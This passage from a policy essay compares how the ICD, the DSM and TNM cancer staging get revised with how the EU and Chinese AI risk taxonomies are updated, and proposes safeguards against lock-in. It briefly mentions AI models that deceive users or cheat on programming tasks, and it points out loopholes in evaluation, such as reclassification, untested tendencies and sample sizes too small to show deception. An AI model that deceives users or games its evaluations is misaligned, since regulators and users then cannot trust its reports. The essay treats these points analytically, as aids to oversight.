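WHO's member states approved ICD-10 in 1990. The United States began using it for death statistics in 1999 but didn't require it for medical bills until October 2015. The 16-year gap suggests that the way a classification is used can delay the adoption of a revision more than the revision's contents do.

Besides money, the scale of the change also helps explain the delay. A few government offices code American deaths, while thousands of hospitals and insurers had to change their billing systems at the same time. The American billing version of ICD-10 also had about 70,000 diagnosis codes, compared with about 14,000 in the version it replaced. Congress and the health department postponed the deadline more than once. ICD-11 took effect in 2022, but American hospitals still bill with ICD-10.

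These delays also limit the DSM. When DSM-5 came out, its disorders had to match codes in the old American version of the ICD, the version about to replace it, and the forthcoming ICD-11.

### The APA's plan for 2026

On January 28, 2026, the APA published a plan for its next manual. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes to keep the initials but change the name to the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. A full assessment would cover four domains:

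- contextual factors, such as poverty, physical illness, daily functioning and quality of life
- biomarkers and other biological factors
- diagnoses, which could be broad or specific
- features that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

One of the planning papers describes a patient with prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record all three diagnoses and their severity, as well as the patient's low income, threatened job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, brain scan results and general anxiety. The committee is also considering giving up the neutrality about causes that the manual has kept since 1980.

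The new DSM would be an online "living document." Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM* (2026) reports that earlier editors had also expected to make digital updates, but many clinicians kept using the printed book, so the two versions diverged. The APA gave no release date.

In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab welcomes much of the plan but objects that it has no domain for psychological factors such as personality traits, which therapists use to choose a treatment. Aftab also wants the manual to show how well researchers have validated each diagnosis and to explain its cutoffs. Robert Spitzer explained the five symptoms required for depression by saying that four had seemed too few and six too many. The APA reportedly required a 12-month wait before diagnosing prolonged grief disorder, longer than the research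 supported, to avoid a public backlash.

The biological domain would start nearly empty, since few disorders have a usable biomarker. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María warns that too much emphasis on biomarkers could turn ordinary distress into a medical problem. Eduard Vieta, who advised on DSM-5, supports the plan but recalls that many of the same changes came up in 2007 and 2008 and were left out of that edition or only partly included.

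Lock-in already affects the new plan, which would let clinicians diagnose "depression" broadly when they don't have enough information for a specific diagnosis. The committee expects clinicians to bill for this under existing codes such as "unspecified depressive disorder". Aftab thinks earlier editions of the manual treated such residual labels as almost second-class.

### What constant updating would cost

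Courts need to know which version applies. Joseph Smith, the Alabama prisoner with five IQ scores, killed a man in 1997, and the Supreme Court issued its final ruling in his case in 2026. The APA published three new versions of the DSM in those 29 years. Annual updates could have produced almost thirty, and lawyers could have argued over whether to use the definition in force at the time of the crime, the trial or the appeal. But freezing a definition also causes trouble. In *Moore v. Texas*, Texas's highest criminal court insisted on a definition of intellectual disability from 1992, and the Supreme Court overturned its decision in 2017. An online manual would need a permanent archive of dated versions, so that a court could choose one and explain why.

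Insurers would probably cope, since they already receive new American ICD codes on a fixed date every October. Edits at unpredictable times would be worse, because insurers might not notice that a change had altered their duties under the federal parity rules.

How much a revision disrupts a long-running study depends on what data the researchers kept. Suppose a team has followed 5,000 children since 2005 and recorded only whether each child had autism. It can't tell which of them would meet a later definition. If it had recorded each symptom separately, it could apply any definition that uses those symptoms, including one nobody had thought of in 2005.

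### How cancer staging changes

Cancer doctors rely on this kind of detail to revise the TNM system, which the French surgeon Pierre Denoix began developing in the 1940s. T describes the size and extent of the original tumor, N whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, and M whether it has spread to distant parts of the body (metastasis). Doctors combine the three into a stage, usually from I to IV, which helps them choose treatments such as surgery, radiation and drugs.

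The system's editors move the boundaries when stages stop predicting survival. In 2016 Brian O'Sullivan and colleagues studied 1,907 patients with throat cancers linked to the human papillomavirus. Five-year survival was 88 percent in stage I, 82 percent in stage II, 84 percent in stage III and 81 percent in stage IVA, so a patient's stage was almost no help in predicting survival. The researchers regrouped the same patients into new stages I to III, with survival of 85, 78 and 53 percent. In the next edition, the editors gave these cancers their own staging rules, which American hospitals began using in 2018.

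TNM's editors have several advantages over the APA. Everyone accepts survival as an outcome, and doctors can record it without knowing the stage. Hospitals also keep the underlying measurements, such as a tumor's size, so researchers can sort old patients by new rules. For one revision of the lung cancer stages, they collected records of more than 90,000 patients from 16 countries. Psychiatrists have no single outcome comparable to survival. A treatment might keep a patient out of the hospital but leave her too sedated to work, and she and her doctor might disagree about whether she was better.

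TNM also doesn't determine who has cancer. A patient whose tumor moves from stage IV to stage I still has a disease that insurers cover, whereas a child who loses an autism diagnosis may lose all the services that came with it. Cancer patients therefore have less reason to fight a revision.

Revising TNM still has drawbacks. American hospitals got an extra year to prepare for the 2018 edition. Moving the boundaries between stages can also make survival seem to improve when it hasn't, as Alvan Feinstein and colleagues showed in 1985. Suppose patients in an early stage live 10, 9, 8 and 5 years, and patients in a late stage live 4, 3 and 2. The averages are 8 and 3. If a new rule moves the patient who lives 5 years to the late stage, the averages rise to 9 and 3.5, although nobody lives any longer. An AI regulator could likewise mistake reclassification for progress, because moving the worst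 "low-risk" models into the "high-risk" group could lower the average number of incidents per model in both groups without making any model safer.

Since 2021 the American Joint Committee on Cancer has released new staging rules for one type of cancer at a time, so revised rules for cervical cancer don't have to wait for those for lung cancer. The American Psychiatric Association could revise its diagnoses the same way.

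### How the AI schemes change

Regulators, unlike the APA, can order everyone to switch to a revised classification on the same day, as Sweden did when it moved traffic to the right side of the road in 1967. But AI changes much faster than mental illness. To deal with this, the tests in both the European and Chinese schemes are revised more often than the categories.

| What changes | GPAI Code | GB/T 45654-2025 |
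|---|---|---|
| The official text | Review at least every two years | Review generally within five years, under China's standardization law |
| The tests | Companies must keep up with the state of the art | Providers update keywords weekly and questions monthly |
| The assessment of one model | For the most capable models, an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions | Retesting after an update, as a suggested measure |

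The two-year review comes from the European Commission, whose AI Office oversees the Code. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, four generations of models will pass between European reviews and ten between Chinese ones. The Chinese list has already outlasted several generations, because the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China kept the 31 risks and the pass mark from February 2024.

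It is sensible to change categories slowly and tests quickly, since a broad heading such as "discriminatory bias" can apply to any model. But if the questions under a heading change every month, a rising score may only mean that the questions got easier. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company that updates its report on a model must describe what changed and why. A regulator would also need to see the new model's answers to some of the old questions.

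The Code could eventually be revised the way TNM is, because companies must monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. The AI Office could check whether models that scored worse on deception later caused more incidents for the same amount of use, and redraw the category if they didn't. There is no such outcome to check for "misalignment with human values", because people would first have to agree on which incidents count as misalignment.

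### Protection for models already on sale

The Code also protects existing products, through the "safe reference model". A company can use one to show that another model needs less scrutiny for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. To serve as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about how the reference works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

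The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the model materially more dangerous. A model that meets all three conditions is exempt from outside evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-month updates.

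This exemption saves work on small or slightly altered models but does little for a new flagship, which will usually score higher than its predecessor. Unlike the note in DSM-5, it can be withdrawn. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. A series of small increases shouldn't let a company avoid full assessment, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment hasn't completed the full process and so can't become a reference that way.

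The protection is weaker for tendencies than for abilities. Two models can have the same hacking score even if one is much more willing to attack strangers. The company must account for known differences in tendencies, but it may not know of any if nobody has tested for them.

The exemption for older models also depends on a date rather than an assessment. If the Commission publishes a revised chapter in 2027 and keeps the phrase "before the publication of this Chapter", a company could argue that every model on sale by then qualifies as a reference. Replacing the phrase with "before July 2025" would prevent this.

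### Six ways to keep errors from becoming permanent

A regulator could keep a short legal list and let researchers use a separate, longer one. The National Institute of Mental Health tried something similar when it moved its research away from DSM categories, which freed researchers to study other groupings but produced no new manual. WHO publishes versions of the ICD for researchers, specialists and primary care, but it keeps them compatible, so none can change much on its own. Separate lists diverge, so research on sycophancy, for example, may be of little help in understanding what counts as flattery under New York's law. Separate lists are still better than one for AI, because researchers need to redraw their categories more often than companies can rewrite their compliance procedures.

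Field trials before a category has legal force would reveal definitions that raters can't apply consistently. The APA ran such trials for DSM-5 but kept its criteria for depression after a poor result, so regulators should decide beforehand which results would keep a category out of the law. Trials of AI categories could take only weeks, because raters can work from stored transcripts. But that may still be too long if a chatbot is encouraging suicide, so a regulator should be able to act on a clear danger before the trial is finished.

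Holding sections for provisional categories have a mixed record. Binge eating disorder spent 19 years in the DSM-IV appendix before becoming a full diagnosis, while gaming disorder went from DSM-5's Section III to the ICD in six years. Such a section works less well for tools clinicians are already supposed to use. The APA put a recommended questionnaire on daily functioning in Section III, and its planning committee now thinks this made the questionnaire look unready. Provisional status also doesn't prevent official use. American regulators, for example, approved Prozac for a condition in the DSM-IV appendix. Maintainers of an AI taxonomy's holding section should therefore state that its entries carry no penalty and set a date for deciding on each one.

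Expiry dates would force that decision for every category. Medicine offers little evidence here, because the DSM's editors have called each edition provisional without making any diagnosis lapse automatically. An expiry date might have ended "ego-dystonic homosexuality" sooner, but it might also have let Asperger's lapse while families still depended on the diagnosis. Expiry dates would also give companies a regular chance to lobby against rules they disliked. A safer version would end a category's penalties after two or three years unless the regulator renewed them, but keep the duty to report. Companies would then keep collecting the evidence needed to decide whether to restore the penalties.

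Mappings between versions have the best record of the six. When the United States moved its death statistics to ICD-10, officials coded a large sample of deaths from 1996 under both the old and the new rules. Under the new rules, they attributed about 30 percent fewer deaths to pneumonia and influenza and about 55 percent more to Alzheimer's disease. Without the double coding, researchers could have mistaken the change in rules for a real rise in deaths from Alzheimer's. AI regulators could apply old and new definitions to the same transcripts if someone has kept the transcripts.

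The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to include at least five random samples from each relevant test in their reports, and lets the AI Office ask for more. Five is far too few for a mapping, because if a model deceives its user in 5 percent of tests, five samples will contain no deception about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Storing thousands of transcripts costs little, though companies would need to remove users' private information. Old transcripts can't show how a retired model would have behaved in a test nobody gave it, so developers should keep old models usable too.

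The last proposal is the "Validity Case" of Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They designed it for claims that AI systems make about people, such as an employer's inference that an applicant is lazy because software predicts she will quit. The employer would have to state the claim, show that the evidence supports that meaning and explain why it applies to this applicant. It would also have to name the changes that require a new assessment. An assessor could then reach one of four findings:

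- the claim has no defensible meaning, so the employer must reformulate or withdraw it
- the evidence is insufficient, so the employer must find more, narrow the use or wait
- the evidence supports a limited use, and only that use may go ahead
- the evidence contradicts the claim, so the employer must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions

The same questions could be asked of claims about AI systems. For example, an assessor could accept from Vaid's experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 resists copying cheats in programming, but not that it is honest with customers. A new model version or a new kind of task would require another assessment. Drug regulators reason similarly when they approve a medicine for one disease and not for others.

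Mukundan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet tested whether their method improves decisions, and that a completed template guarantees nothing. The method would need expensive assessors, who might disagree with each other as much as psychiatrists do. Regulators could limit the cost by requiring a Validity Case only for categories that carry a penalty. A Validity Case would have been useful for the DSM's cutoffs, since the APA would have had to explain why depression requires five symptoms.

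### Why have an official list at all

All six safeguards cost money, and a government could avoid that expense by not adopting a list. Officials, insurers and buyers would still have to decide which behavior was acceptable, and each would use its own definitions. Before the first DSM, the United States had several competing systems for classifying mental disorders, including separate ones for the military. Private lists can also be harder to challenge. Families could fight the autism merger because the APA had published its draft, but a company that fails a private audit may never see the thresholds it missed.

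An official list is therefore worth having for behavior that already affects what companies may sell. Regulators should keep it short, publish it in dated versions, and save the transcripts behind their decisions. Behavior that nobody can yet define or measure consistently can stay on the research list.

If lock-in affects AI lists as it has affected the DSM, regulators will add protections for existing products more readily than they remove categories. The Code's ten propensities, its four mandatory risks and China's 31 risks make 45 entries. At least 43 should still be in the official texts at the end of 2028, counting any that have been absorbed into broader entries. If the Commission adds a mandatory risk to the Code by then, it will also give models already on sale an exemption or at least six months to comply.
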